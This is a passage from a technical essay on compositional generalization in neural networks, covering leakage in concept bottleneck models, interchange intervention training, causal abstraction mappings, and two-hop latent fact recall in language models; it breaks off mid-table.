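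Later work has not settled the matter. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) objects that the earlier negative results came only from VAEs that use a single number per factor, and proposes using vectors instead. But Liang and colleagues used one-hot and local-bump codes, which are vectors, and their decoders failed too. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) cites newer studies in which networks with compositional representations failed because they memorised or found shortcuts. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still describes the relationship between disentanglement and compositional generalization as unclear.

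### Outputs that can read only the supervised concepts

The memorising network for the digit task had zero loss because its pair units bypassed the supervised values. A concept bottleneck model has no such bypass because it computes the answer only from a list of named concepts. One part of the network, g, maps the input to the concepts, and a second part, h, maps the concepts to the answer, so the prediction is h(g(x)). For example, g might turn motion sensor readings into a score for "increased tremors", and h might use this and other scores to diagnose Parkinson's disease. Developers can train both parts together, or train g on concept labels first and then h on g's outputs.

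The bottleneck is less strict than it looks because most of these models use soft concepts. A soft concept is a probability such as 0.93, whereas a hard concept is either 0 or 1. The exact value of the probability can carry information unrelated to the concept, an effect researchers call leakage.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) used handwritten digits to show that concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts themselves. They removed all fours and fives from the data and trained g to score two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", so the right answer was always no. They then froze g and trained h to decide from the two scores whether a digit was odd or even. The true concepts are useless for this task, so accuracy should have been 50 per cent, but it was 69 per cent. Each score depends on how far an image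 lies from the concept's boundary, and this distance carries information about which digit the image shows. g was never trained to pass on this information, because its training ended before the odd-or-even task was introduced.

A second experiment shows how leakage can replace a missing part of a computation. Three independent numbers are each equally likely to be positive or negative, and the task is to predict whether at least two are positive. The bottleneck has concepts for the signs of the first two numbers but not the third. If the first two signs agree, they determine the answer. If they differ, which happens half the time, the answer depends entirely on the third.

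Mahinpei and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The two true signs fail to separate such a pair only when both cases have mixed signs, which happens a quarter of the time. Guessing is then right half the time, so the best possible AUC from these two signs is 1 − ¼ × ½ = 0.875. A network trained on the true signs scored exactly that, while the jointly trained bottleneck model scored 0.999. Each of the bottleneck model's two concept scores also predicted the third sign, with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding an unlabelled unit for the missing concept did not solve the problem, because the unit did not reliably learn that concept.

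*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as the information that the soft concepts ĉ add about the answer y once the hard concepts c are known:

$$I_{\text{leakage}} = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

where H measures the remaining uncertainty. In the three-number task, the two hard concepts leave one bit of uncertainty half the time, or half a bit on average. A model that answers almost perfectly must have leaked nearly all of that half bit.

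In the digit task, the score for f(a) could likewise vary slightly with b, which would let later layers recognise individual training pairs. Making the bottleneck hard, by rounding every score to 0 or 1, would remove these small variations. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture a surprising amount of information about the input. The layers after a hard bottleneck can also still memorise training examples.

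Low leakage does not prove that a model reasons with its concepts, either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four types of concept model, using one training run of each. On its measure of extra information about the answer, where higher scores mean more leakage, the standard bottleneck model scored 0.052 and the highest-scoring model 0.108. The lowest score, 0.002, came from a model that predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

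### Correcting the concepts by hand

Supporters of concept bottlenecks can reply that, even with some leakage, a person can still correct the concept scores. If a doctor sees that the model has wrongly scored "increased tremors" at 0.9, she can set the score to 0 and h will recompute the diagnosis. An ordinary probe doesn't allow this, because changing its prediction has no effect on the network. The reply is right about causal use, because a bottleneck model's answer depends on its concept scores by construction, and correcting a score shows how the answer depends on it.

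Correcting a concept score also erases any leaked information it carried. In the three-number task, if both concept scores are replaced with the true signs, the second part of the network has no information about the third number, and its AUC falls from 0.999 to at most 0.875. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) found that this connection between leakage and interventions extends beyond toy tasks, since their measures of leakage strongly predicted how models behaved under interventions. They also found substantial leakage in concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector, whatever settings they used. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage can occur even when the concepts are accurate, and that it doesn't directly affect the model's performance. This makes it hard to notice without such measures.

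Corrections can test composition only if they produce combinations that the second part of the network was not trained on. In the digit task, one could set the bottleneck to 7 and 6, the values for the held-out pair (3, 5), and check whether the network outputs 3. Liang and colleagues in effect ran this test. Their decoder received the exact coordinates of every held-out position, as if someone had already corrected every concept. It still drew several bumps, even though there was no leakage.

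## Probe losses compared with training on counterfactual behaviour

The decoder in Liang and colleagues' study had exact coordinates but did not learn to combine them. A network may therefore need a training signal for the combining step itself, which interchange intervention training provides. Geiger and colleagues compared this training with a probe loss on three tasks. Their comparison of the two methods is the most direct, although on one task the methods did not receive the same information.

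### One training step

The researcher supplies an algorithm that the network should implement and a mapping from the algorithm's variables to parts of the network. In the digit task, the mapping might assign f(a) to the first half of a hidden state. Each training step uses a base input, which the network has to answer, and a source input, which provides a replacement for part of the hidden state.

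In this example, the base is (8, 5) and the source is (3, 1). As in the swap test, the experimenter copies the first half of the hidden state from the source run into the base run, and the remaining layers compute an answer from this mixed state. The experimenter makes the same replacement in the algorithm, using f(3) = 7 instead of f(8) = 2 and keeping g(5) = 6. The algorithm's answer changes from 8 to 3, and the loss compares the network's output with 3.

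Write x for the base, x′ for the source, v for the part of the hidden state that changes hands, r for the rest of it and D for the downstream layers. If y*(x, x′) is the algorithm's answer after the swap, the loss is

$$L_{\text{swap}} = \sum_{x,\,x'} \ell\big(D(v(x'), r(x)),\; y^*(x,x')\big)$$

The gradient of this loss trains D and then divides between the two runs, so the upstream weights, which both runs share, receive two updates:

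$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_{\text{up}}} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v}\,\frac{\partial v(x')}{\partial \theta_{\text{up}}} + \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial r}\,\frac{\partial r(x)}{\partial \theta_{\text{up}}}$$

A probe loss would require the first half of the state to encode 7 in a form that the probe can read, whereas the swap loss allows any encoding, as long as swapping it changes the answer to match.

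Researchers can also use swaps to enforce independence. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes a version in which the source differs from the base only in variables that should not matter, and the network learns to ignore the difference. In the digit task, copying the f(a) half from (3, 1) into a run on (3, 7) should leave the answer unchanged.

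All these versions require a researcher who already knows the algorithm. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) explores an alternative in which the learner is not given the algorithm and has to infer regularities from the effects of interventions.

### Correct answers with the wrong structure

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that should answer "true" only if both its inputs are true. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are 1 for true and 0 for false. The intended algorithm keeps the first input in one hidden unit and the second input in another. The network starts with

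$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2$$

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. The sum is 1.05 for (1, 1), 0.5 for (1, 0), 0.55 for (0, 1) and 0 for (0, 0), so all four answers are correct.

Suppose h₁ is taken from a run on (1, 0), where it is 0.45, and h₂ from a run on (0, 1), where it is 0.5. Both units should represent "true", so the algorithm outputs "true". But their sum is only 0.95, so the network outputs "false". On the input (1, 1), each unit gets an extra 0.05 from the other unit's input, and the network relies on these extras to pass the threshold.

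With 16 ordered pairs of base and source and two units to swap, there are 32 possible swaps. The algorithm outputs "true" after eight of them, and the network matches it on only two. In four of the other six the sum is exactly 1, and in two it is 0.95. The network gets the remaining 24 swaps right, so its interchange accuracy is 26 out of 32, or 81.25 per cent. That is only 6.25 percentage points better than a network that always outputs "false".

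A single update on the swap with the sum of 0.95 corrects all six errors, which brings interchange accuracy to 100 per cent, and the four ordinary answers remain correct. The update raises the weight of 0.45 to 0.5012 and the weight of 0.5 to 0.5512, lowers the threshold from 1 to 0.9488 and slightly increases the weights on the two hidden units. The two weights of 0.05 do not change, so each unit still responds a little to the wrong input. Interchange accuracy compares only answers, so it misses this mixing unless an answer changes.

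### What zero loss guarantees

If the swap loss is zero for every pair of inputs, every swap gives the intended algorithm's answer, because a sum of non-negative terms is zero only if each term is zero. Researchers then call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network. The reverse doesn't hold, since the small network above reaches 100 per cent interchange accuracy while its loss is still positive. The guarantee at zero loss is one reason researchers also use the method to build test models with a known circuit.

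The guarantee covers only the swaps in the sum, and the choice of swaps matters a great deal in the digit task. The 80 training pairs form 6,400 ordered pairs of base and source. Copying the f(a) half from (3, 1) into a run on (8, 5) should produce the answer to (3, 5), which is a held-out combination. One in five swaps (1,280) targets a held-out combination in this way, with 64 swaps for each held-out pair. If one half of the state depends only on a and the other only on b, zero loss on all 6,400 swaps guarantees a correct answer to every held-out pair, but training on those swaps supplies the held-out answers as labels.

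Suppose the experimenter leaves out these 1,280 swaps. The network can hold f(a) and g(b) in the two halves of its state and still look up its answers in 80 pair units downstream. The remaining swaps all lead to combinations from the training set, so the swap loss is zero and interchange accuracy on these swaps is 100 per cent, but the network still has no answer for (3, 5). Counterfactual training can therefore guarantee that a network uses a value without guaranteeing that it combines values by a general rule.

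### Four handwritten digits

The first of the three tasks uses images of four handwritten digits in a two-by-two grid. The top left digit is a pointer that determines which of the other digits the network has to name. A pointer from 0 to 3 selects the top right digit, 4 to 6 selects the bottom left, and 7 to 9 selects the bottom right. In training, the digits 1, 2 and 3 never appeared at the top right, 4, 5 and 6 never appeared at the bottom left, and 0, 7, 8 and 9 never appeared at the bottom right. Each of these digits did appear elsewhere in the grid.

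The intended algorithm recognises the four digits separately and then uses the pointer to choose one. Geiger and colleagues used ResNet18, a standard convolutional image network, and assigned each digit to the quarter of an early layer in the same position. For the probe loss, they trained four linear classifiers, each predicting one digit from its quarter. They also tested data augmentation, which replaces a random quarter of one image with a random quarter of another and uses the algorithm to compute the new answer. This method has no internal targets. The table gives percentages.

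| Training | Held-out accuracy | Interchange accuracy, training images | Interchange accuracy, held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00 | 88.80 | 20.60 |
| Probe loss | 0.00 | 89.35 | 20.50 |
| Counterfactual | 93.93 | 99.00 | 94.85 |
| Counterfactual and probe loss | 96.01 | 99.10 | 96.64 |
| Data augmentation | 90.90 | 98.90 | 92.00 |
| Counterfactual, no swaps between positions | 0.09 | 99.47 | 16.88 |

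The probe loss barely changed any of the three scores. The ordinary network already had an interchange accuracy of 88.80 per cent on training images. Geiger and colleagues attribute this to convolutions, which keep information from different parts of an image separate.

### Why the pointer task is an unequal test

The last row of the table shows that the high held-out accuracy of counterfactual training depended on swapping states between positions. In the main version, the researchers could, for example, copy the state for a 2 at the bottom left into the quarter for the top right. If the pointer selected the top right, the target was then 2, which gave the network a labelled example of a 2 at the top right. The training images never contained that combination. When the researchers allowed only swaps within the same position, held-out accuracy fell from 93.93 to 0.09 per cent.

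Interchange accuracy on training images was still 99.47 per cent. This network resembles the memorising solution to the digit task. Its output follows the swapped values in nearly all familiar cases, but the rule doesn't extend to unfamiliar ones.

The probe loss had no equivalent of the swaps between positions. The four probes had separate weights, and the top right probe never trained on a 1, 2 or 3, so nothing in the loss required that quarter of the layer to represent these digits. The network may not have had the right values, so the score of 0.00 per cent is poor evidence that a network with the right values fails to combine them.

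The choice of layer also put the probe loss at a disadvantage. In ResNet18, only one convolutional layer comes before the supervised state, so the probe loss directly trained only a small part of the network. A linear classifier can recognise most handwritten digits from raw pixels, so even that part may have needed little change.

Data augmentation, which exposes the network to new combinations without any internal supervision, reached 90.90 per cent, about three points less than counterfactual training. The published figures for this task include no measure of variation between runs. Similar results are to be expected, because a convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere. The early state for a 2 therefore hardly depends on where the 2 is, and moving the state is almost the same as moving the image.

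The missing comparison would give both methods the same information. The probe loss would use a single classifier for all four positions, and neither method would train on a combination from the test, whether as an image or through a swap. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) makes a similarly controlled comparison for the related problem of finding variables inside language models. It varies the pairing of base and source independently of the output target, and finds that well-chosen pairs help little on their own.

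### Navigation on a grid

The second task is a fairer test of the probe loss. An agent on a grid receives a command that refers to an object, such as a yellow square, and the network must output the actions that take the agent there. The intended algorithm extracts the object's size, colour and shape from the command, finds the object and computes its horizontal and vertical distance from the agent. Geiger and colleagues assigned size, colour and shape to three blocks of 25 numbers in the state that encodes the command. They assigned the two distances to the two halves of the first state of the decoder, which outputs the actions.

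There were four held-out tests. In the colour test, training included yellow circles and red squares but no commands about yellow squares. The size test withheld small cylinders in the same way. In the direction test, no training target lay to the southwest of the agent, and the length test required more than ten actions, the maximum in training. The table gives the percentage of action sequences that were entirely correct, averaged over three runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

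| Training | New colour | New size | New direction | New length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.0 (6.3) | 41.7 (6.2) | 0.0 (0.0) | 5.7 (3.4) |
| Probe loss | 76.9 (5.0) | 39.5 (7.7) | 0.0 (0.0) | 9.1 (5.3) |
| Counterfactual | 74.1 (6.0) | 65.7 (4.3) | 0.3 (0.1) | 10.2 (6.1) |
| Both | 80.4 (0.9) | 74.8 (0.0) | 14.7 (3.5) | 25.8 (0.4) |

On new colours, the probe loss alone raised accuracy by 21 points to 76.91 per cent. Counterfactual training reached 74.12 per cent, a difference well within the variation between runs. The probe loss also raised interchange accuracy on this test from 44.26 to 68.42 per cent, close to the 70.63 per cent of counterfactual training. The probes for colour and shape were trained on both "yellow" and "square", unlike the probes in the pointer task. These results are good evidence that a probe loss on separate values can make a network use them and can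 improve its answers to unseen combinations.

The effect was not reliable. On the size test, which has the same form as the colour test, the probe loss did no better than ordinary training, while counterfactual training gained 24 points.

Some of that gain may again come from labels for new combinations. If the size state from a command about a small square replaces the one in a run on a big cylinder, the label is a route to a small cylinder. Geiger and colleagues define the loss as a sum over all pairs of examples. Such labels are not always enough. Counterfactual training alone almost never solved the direction test, even though swapping the horizontal distances of a target in the southeast and one in the northwest would create a target in the southwest.

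Using both losses gave the highest accuracy on all four tests, and on new directions and lengths the gain was much larger than the sum of the gains from each loss alone. This may be because the probe loss gives each value a definite place in the state, which makes it easier for the swap loss to train later layers to use the value. The experiments do not test this explanation.

### Relations between sentences

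In the third task, BERT had to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker happily eats some stale bread" contradicts "some angry baker does not eat some bread". The supervised intermediate value was the relation between the two verb phrases. In this example, "happily eats some stale bread" entails "eat some bread", and the network has to combine this relation with the quantifiers "every" and "some" and the word "not".

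An earlier BERT model had reached about 90 per cent accuracy on this dataset but represented the relation between phrases only partly. Geiger and colleagues assigned the relation to the hidden state above the verb of the first sentence, and tried six layers. When they used layer 6 or later, counterfactual training brought both accuracy and interchange accuracy to almost 100 per cent. Accuracy was lower when they used the first few layers, perhaps because BERT had too few layers before that point to compute the relation. In the later layers, adding a probe loss again gave the best results.

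Data augmentation, which swapped whole verb phrases between examples, also produced perfect answers, but interchange accuracy stayed very low. In the pointer task, augmentation had scored more than 90 per cent on both measures. The difference probably comes from the architecture. A convolutional network tends to keep each digit's information above the digit, whereas BERT can store a relation between two phrases above any word. The low score shows that BERT did not store the relation where the researchers looked, but it may have computed the relation elsewhere or solved the task without it.

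### Mappings that do the computing

Interchange accuracy depends on which part of the network the researcher assigns to each variable. Geiger and colleagues report that this choice substantially affected performance on the navigation task. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses the method for patients with type 1 diabetes, also notes that different mappings can give different results.

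When a network was not trained on swaps, researchers often search for the coordinates to swap. Distributed alignment search learns a rotation of the hidden state such that swapping a few of the rotated coordinates changes the output as intended. This can be a stricter test than probing. In *pyvene*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) looked for a representation of gender in the language model Pythia-6.9B, using prompts such as "Sarah walked because", which the model should continue with "she". A linear probe was 100 per cent accurate at almost every layer and word position, but the learned swaps worked at far fewer of them.

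A search with a more flexible mapping can succeed too easily. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that unrestricted mappings can align any network with any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. The main ones are that the network solves the task, that each hidden state preserves all information about the input, and that every layer has some state leading to each possible output. The mapping can then do all the computing itself, by recovering the input from the hidden state, computing the algorithm's output after a swap, and choosing a state that makes the network produce that output.

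Their experiments show that gradient descent can find such mappings. In one task, the network must judge whether the objects match in both of two pairs or in neither. With a flexible mapping, an untrained network with random weights reached an interchange accuracy of over 80 per cent. On sentences like the one in which John gives Mary a book, language models with random weights reached 100 per cent, although they could not do the task at all. The mappings did not carry over to sentences with new names, so testing on inputs that differ from those used in the search can expose some false alignments.

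This objection applies less to the three experiments of Geiger and colleagues. They fixed the mapping before training and gave each variable its own block of neurons, so the network had to adapt to the mapping. The objection matters more for networks trained with a probe loss alone, where a fixed mapping may miss a value that the network represents, while a flexible one may compute the value itself.

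Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, reply that a claim about which algorithm a network implements only makes sense relative to a class of permitted mappings. In a network trained on the same-or-different task, no set of neurons matched the expected algorithm's variables, but rotating the hidden state was enough to reveal them. They knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. Sutter and colleagues likewise suggest linear mappings where there is reason to expect linear features, but see no principled way to choose a mapping in other cases. More recently, *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) uses swaps to learn a non-linear mapping, while *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026)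 allows only linear maps of limited size.

### False features under linear mappings

The problem remains when mappings are restricted to linear ones. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear mapping can connect a value that the network records but does not use with a direction that controls its output. In its hypothetical example, a language model has an extra neuron u that records whether the subject of a sentence is male (−1) or female (+1). No later layer reads this neuron. Another direction, v, determines whether the next verb is singular or plural.

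Let u be −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine, and let v be −1 for singular and +1 for plural. The state can be described by new coordinates z₁ = u and z₂ = v − u, which are an invertible linear function of u and v. "The man" has coordinates (−1, 0), and "the woman" has (1, −2). Copying z₁ from "the woman" into "the man" gives (1, 0). Since v = z₁ + z₂, this changes v from −1 to 1, and the model now prefers a plural verb. The swap makes it look as if gender controls the number of the verb, which is false in the original network.

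The same thing happened with the plausible hypothesis that Llama 3.1 8B computes a separate value for the carried 1 when it adds numbers such as 27 and 64. If it does, replacing this value with the one from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had not revealed such a value, but a slightly more flexible linear mapping found two dimensions where the replacement produced the expected changes. When these dimensions were removed, however, the model still solved 98.8 per cent of the additions, compared with 99.1 per cent before. This doesn't prove that the dimensions were unused, because networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts, but it is strong evidence against the original interpretation.

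This kind of error is a particular risk with networks trained with a probe loss, because the loss is designed to create a direction that separates inputs by the chosen value, whether or not later layers use it. In such a network, a successful swap under a learned linear mapping is weaker evidence of causal use than a successful swap at a location the researcher fixed in advance.

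## Language models trained to combine facts internally

In a large language model, an intermediate value is often a fact. To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", a model has to recall that John Lennon performed the song and then that his wife was Yoko Ono. Lennon is the linking entity, the answer to the first step and the subject of the second. Models do much better on such two-step questions when they can write out the first step. When they have to answer immediately, the linking entity can exist only in their hidden states, and a developer might try to train the model to represent it there. Balesni, Korbak and Evans tried this in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024, revised November 2025).

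### Two-step questions about invented facts

Real facts make a poor test because the pretraining text may already contain the answer to the two-step question. Balesni and colleagues therefore invented 693 triplets of two people and a city. In one of them, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The researchers then took four already trained language models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) and fine-tuned them on questions about the triplets.

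The training data contained both facts of every triplet, always in separate documents. For 450 triplets, it also contained the two-step question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", once with the reasoning written out and once with only the city as the answer. The researchers kept the two-step questions for the other 243 triplets for testing. With 30 paraphrases of each question and answer, the training set had 68,580 examples.

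All four models learned the single facts and could combine them on the new questions when they wrote out their reasoning, but their accuracy was at chance when they had to answer directly. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers also compared the loss on the correct cities with the loss on the same cities in shuffled order. The two losses were nearly equal throughout training, so the models did not assign noticeably higher probability to the correct answers.

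This test is harder than the digit task because the linking entity of a test question never served as a link in training. In the digit task, every value of f(a) takes part in eight training pairs, so the downstream layers get practice in using it. The 450 training questions also put little pressure on a model to combine facts, because it can store each answer as a third fact, such as that Russ goes with Showing. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that each linking entity appeared in two single facts and at most one two-step question, and that earlier work on small transformers had found the ratio of two-step questions to single facts to be crucial.

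### Two interventions inside the model

A transformer runs its layers in a fixed order, so to combine two facts in a single pass, it has to look up the spouse in an earlier layer than the birthplace. If training had stored the facts at random depths, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and the models should have answered around half of the questions correctly. The order of storage was therefore at most part of the problem.

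Balesni and colleagues trained only layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B on the facts needed for the first step of each question, and only layers 12 to 24 on the facts needed for the second. They then trained all layers on the two-step questions, and ran this whole cycle twice. The loss on new questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance. Training in stages also weakened the model's recall of single facts, which makes the failure a little less conclusive.

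The other intervention was a probe loss on the linking entity. The researchers took the hidden state h after block 10 of Llama's 32 blocks, at the last token of the phrase describing the linking entity. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and in the question about *Imagine* the last token of that phrase is "gine". They multiplied an auxiliary loss L_aux on h by a small coefficient and added it to the usual language-modelling loss.

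They tried two versions. The "logit lens" version reads h with the model's own output layer, as if block 10 were the last block, and trains the model to predict the name of the linking entity there:

$$L_{\text{aux}} = -\log\,\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h)\big)_{e_2}$$

W_U is the matrix that turns a hidden state into a score for every token, norm rescales h, and e₂ is the token for the linking entity. The "embed lens" version pushes h towards the model's input vector for e₂ by rewarding a high cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The best coefficients were 0.01 for the logit lens and 0.1 for the embed lens. Neither version raised the accuracy of direct answers to new two-step questions above chance.

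### A feature that did not generalise

The auxiliary loss reached zero on the training questions but stayed close to chance on new ones, with a cross-entropy of around 10 for the logit lens and a cosine similarity of around 0.2 for the embed lens. A cross-entropy of 10 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000 for the right name. Llama had apparently memorised which name to represent for each training question. It had not learned to recall a spouse halfway through a new question, although it could name the same spouse in answer to a one-step question.

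The result is therefore weak evidence about composition. On the new questions, block 10 did not supply the linking entity, so the later blocks had nothing to combine. Block 10 did supply it on the training questions, but the model could have answered those from memory, and the researchers made no swaps to check. The method failed in the early layers, where supervising a value on 450 questions did not teach the model to compute it for others. Montero and colleagues saw a similar failure in encoders they trained to output the factors of an image.

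Balesni and colleagues also point out that their loss rewards the model for representing the linking entity, but not for using it to look up the second fact. They suggest an objective that would also make the answer sensitive to the hidden state, but this would require second-order gradients (gradients of gradients), which are difficult to compute for large models trained on many processors. Interchange intervention training would reward the model for using the linking entity with only ordinary gradients. It could copy the hidden state for one linking entity into a question about another and require the city that matches the copied entity.

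### Facts that the models did combine

Llama 3 8B gave some correct direct answers when both facts of a triplet always appeared in the same training document. This may not be composition. Balesni and colleagues suspect that when a document mentions Russ and later Showing, the model learns to associate the two directly, without going through Hay. When facts about ten other triplets separated the two relevant facts, accuracy fell back to chance, but the loss stayed slightly better than chance. The model also had some success without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the two facts along with ten unrelated triplets.

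The best evidence of composition came from pairing an invented fact with a real one. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on invented facts, such as that the favourite programming language of a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen is Scala. They then asked about Scala's creator or release year without naming the language. No text from before the experiment could contain the answer, and the fine-tuning data included no two-step questions. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model answered about 20 per cent of the questions correctly. It could recall over 99 per cent of the invented facts and about 65 per cent of the real ones. If it had combined every pair of facts it could recall, it would have scored about 65 per cent, so its actual score was a little under a third of that.

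Balesni and colleagues could not explain why one real fact makes such a difference. A later experiment with small transformers suggests an answer.

### Facts that a network has never used as a second step

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 facts about 2,000 made-up entities. They also trained it on 273,600 two-step questions, about seven for every fact that could occur in them. They kept 5 per cent of the facts out of these questions, so the network learned those facts only as single facts. They tested the network on four kinds of new questions.

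| First fact used in two-step training | Second fact used in two-step training | Result | Similar case in Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect after long training | |
| No | Yes | Improved later in training | Invented fact, then real fact |
| Yes | No | Near chance | |
| No | No | Near chance | Two invented facts |

Whether the network could learn to answer depended only on how the second fact had appeared in training. This fits the results for Llama if facts such as Scala's creator often appeared in its pretraining text as the second step of an inference, which nobody has checked.

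When the network succeeded, it did so by grokking, long after it had fitted its training questions. Balesni and colleagues cite 2024 work in which small transformers formed two-step circuits the same way, over 50 passes through the data. Those circuits also failed on facts outside the training distribution.

Zhang and colleagues located the linking entity in the network's hidden state at layer 5, then replaced that state with one from a different single fact that leads to the same entity. In natural language, this would be like replacing a state from "the author of *Emma*" with one from "the sister of Cassandra Austen", since both lead to Jane Austen. Early in training, the replacement usually made the network's answer wrong. Later, the answer stayed correct after the replacement, and the network's accuracy on new questions rose at the same time. Replacing the state with random noise lowered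 accuracy, so the network depended on it. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) likewise found that a network's representations of the same linking entity converge as it learns to answer two-step questions.

The linking entity was therefore represented consistently, but on some questions the upper layers could not use it. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how the network learns single facts, with the lower layers looking up the answer and the upper layers only passing it on. For single facts, a linear map from layer 5 predicted the final hidden state almost perfectly, whereas two-step questions required more computation after that layer. The upper layers learn to look up a fact from a hidden state only if that fact was the second step of a training question.

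A further experiment supports this explanation. The researchers trained only the upper layers, from layer 5 onwards, on the facts that had never served as a second step. These layers received the hidden states for an entity and a relation instead of words, and had to produce the answer. Although this training contained no two-step questions, it substantially improved accuracy on the two kinds of question that had failed. In this network, the upstream layers already supplied a usable linking entity, and composition improved once the downstream weights were trained to use one, which a probe loss does not do.

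### Two-step recall in pretrained models

Large pretrained models often represent the linking entity without any internal supervision, and can even rank it above the correct answer. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) studied prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is" in Llama 2 7B, where the correct answer is Leopold. In 568 cases about people, it compared how the model ranked the correct answer and two wrong ones. The model ranked the correct answer first in 52.3 per cent of cases and the linking entity, here Mozart's mother Maria, first in 42.4 per cent. In the remaining 5.3 per cent, it skipped the first step and ranked the equivalent of Mozart's own wife first.

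Llama 2's errors seem to come from retrieving the features of the linking entity too late. When the model recalls a single fact, layers 7 to 20 retrieve general features of the person, and layers 20 to 31 combine these with the relation to produce a name. On the questions it got wrong, the model retrieved the linking entity's features around layer 28, which left only the last few layers to work on the second fact. Those layers raised the score of the correct answer, but raised the score of the linking entity more.

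This could also help explain why the auxiliary loss of Balesni and colleagues did not generalise. If Llama 3 recalls facts at similar depths, a target at block 10 requires the linking entity well before the model would usually produce it, so the model would have to learn a separate way to produce it. A target at a later block would be easier to meet but would leave fewer blocks for the second lookup. Using the logit lens might also make the model more likely to answer with the linking entity. That can't explain the failure on invented facts, though, because Balesni and colleagues only allowed Llama to answer with one of the cities.

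Some pretrained models carry out both steps. In an analysis cited by Balesni and colleagues, Lindsey and others traced how the internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku influence one another. They found two-step circuits alongside shortcuts that lead straight to the answer, so a correct answer from such a model could come from either.

Accuracy on real facts has risen considerably. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tested models on questions whose answers are unlikely to appear in any text, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Without written reasoning, GPT-4 answered 9.7 per cent of two-step questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 31 per cent, and Gemini 3 Pro 60 per cent. On three-step questions, they scored 3.9, 7 and 34 per cent. All the models were at or near chance on four-step questions. More capable models have appeared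 since, and they may score higher.

Gemini's score is less certain because users cannot switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt counted responses with visible reasoning as wrong, but the model may sometimes have reasoned without returning the text. For both Gemini and Opus 4, the prompts also included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. These numbers carry no information about the answer but give the model more positions at which to compute. They raised Gemini's score on two-step questions from 46 to 60 per cent and Opus 4's from 17 to 31 per cent.

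Greenblatt also asked models for sums of two facts, which resemble the digit task more closely because the model can recall both values in parallel and then combine them. One example is the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which Euler died (92 + 76 = 168). Claude Opus 4.5 got 85.7 per cent of such sums right, and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0 per cent. When the models had to use the sum for another lookup, naming the element with that atomic number, accuracy fell to 7.3 and 36.0 per cent respectively.

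Smaller models often fail at even the simplest combinations of facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports tests in which the prompt gave three people's birth years and described each of three other people as born in the same year as one of them. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, chose the right year about 50 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of this advantage. By contrast, Opus 4.5 answered two- and three-step questions perfectly when Greenblatt's prompt listed the relevant facts and repeated the problem. Pretraining on text can therefore teach composition, but apparently only at a large scale.

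### Training a model to repeat a name

A model learns "Russ's spouse is Hay" by producing Hay as an output, and "Hay was born in Showing" by receiving Hay as an input. Balesni and colleagues suspect that it represents Hay differently in these two roles. In September 2025, Lin, Chen and Xu's *Identity Bridge* proposed remedying this by adding training examples in which the input is a linking entity, such as Hay, and the correct output is the same entity. They call this a zero-hop task, because the model doesn't have to recall anything.

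In the simplest version, relation r₁ links each subject a_i to one intermediate entity b_i, and relation r₂ links b_i to one answer c_i. Training included both single-step facts, (a_i, r₁) → b_i and (b_i, r₂) → c_i, but no two-step questions (a_i, r₁, r₂). Small transformers failed on the two-step questions when trained on these facts alone, but performed well when training also included the examples b_i → b_i.

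Lin and colleagues explain this with a simplified model that gives each input token one row of scores for all possible outputs and adds up the rows. The row for r₂ raises the scores of all the final answers, so the row for a_i has to give c_i a higher score than the others, although no training example pairs a_i with c_i. The higher score comes from gradient descent, which tends towards a score matrix with a small nuclear norm. This norm is low when rows share the same structure.

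The following table shows how strongly each row favours the matching output, with the trained entries set to their minimum of 1.

| Row | Favours its own b_i | Favours its own c_i |
|---|---|---|
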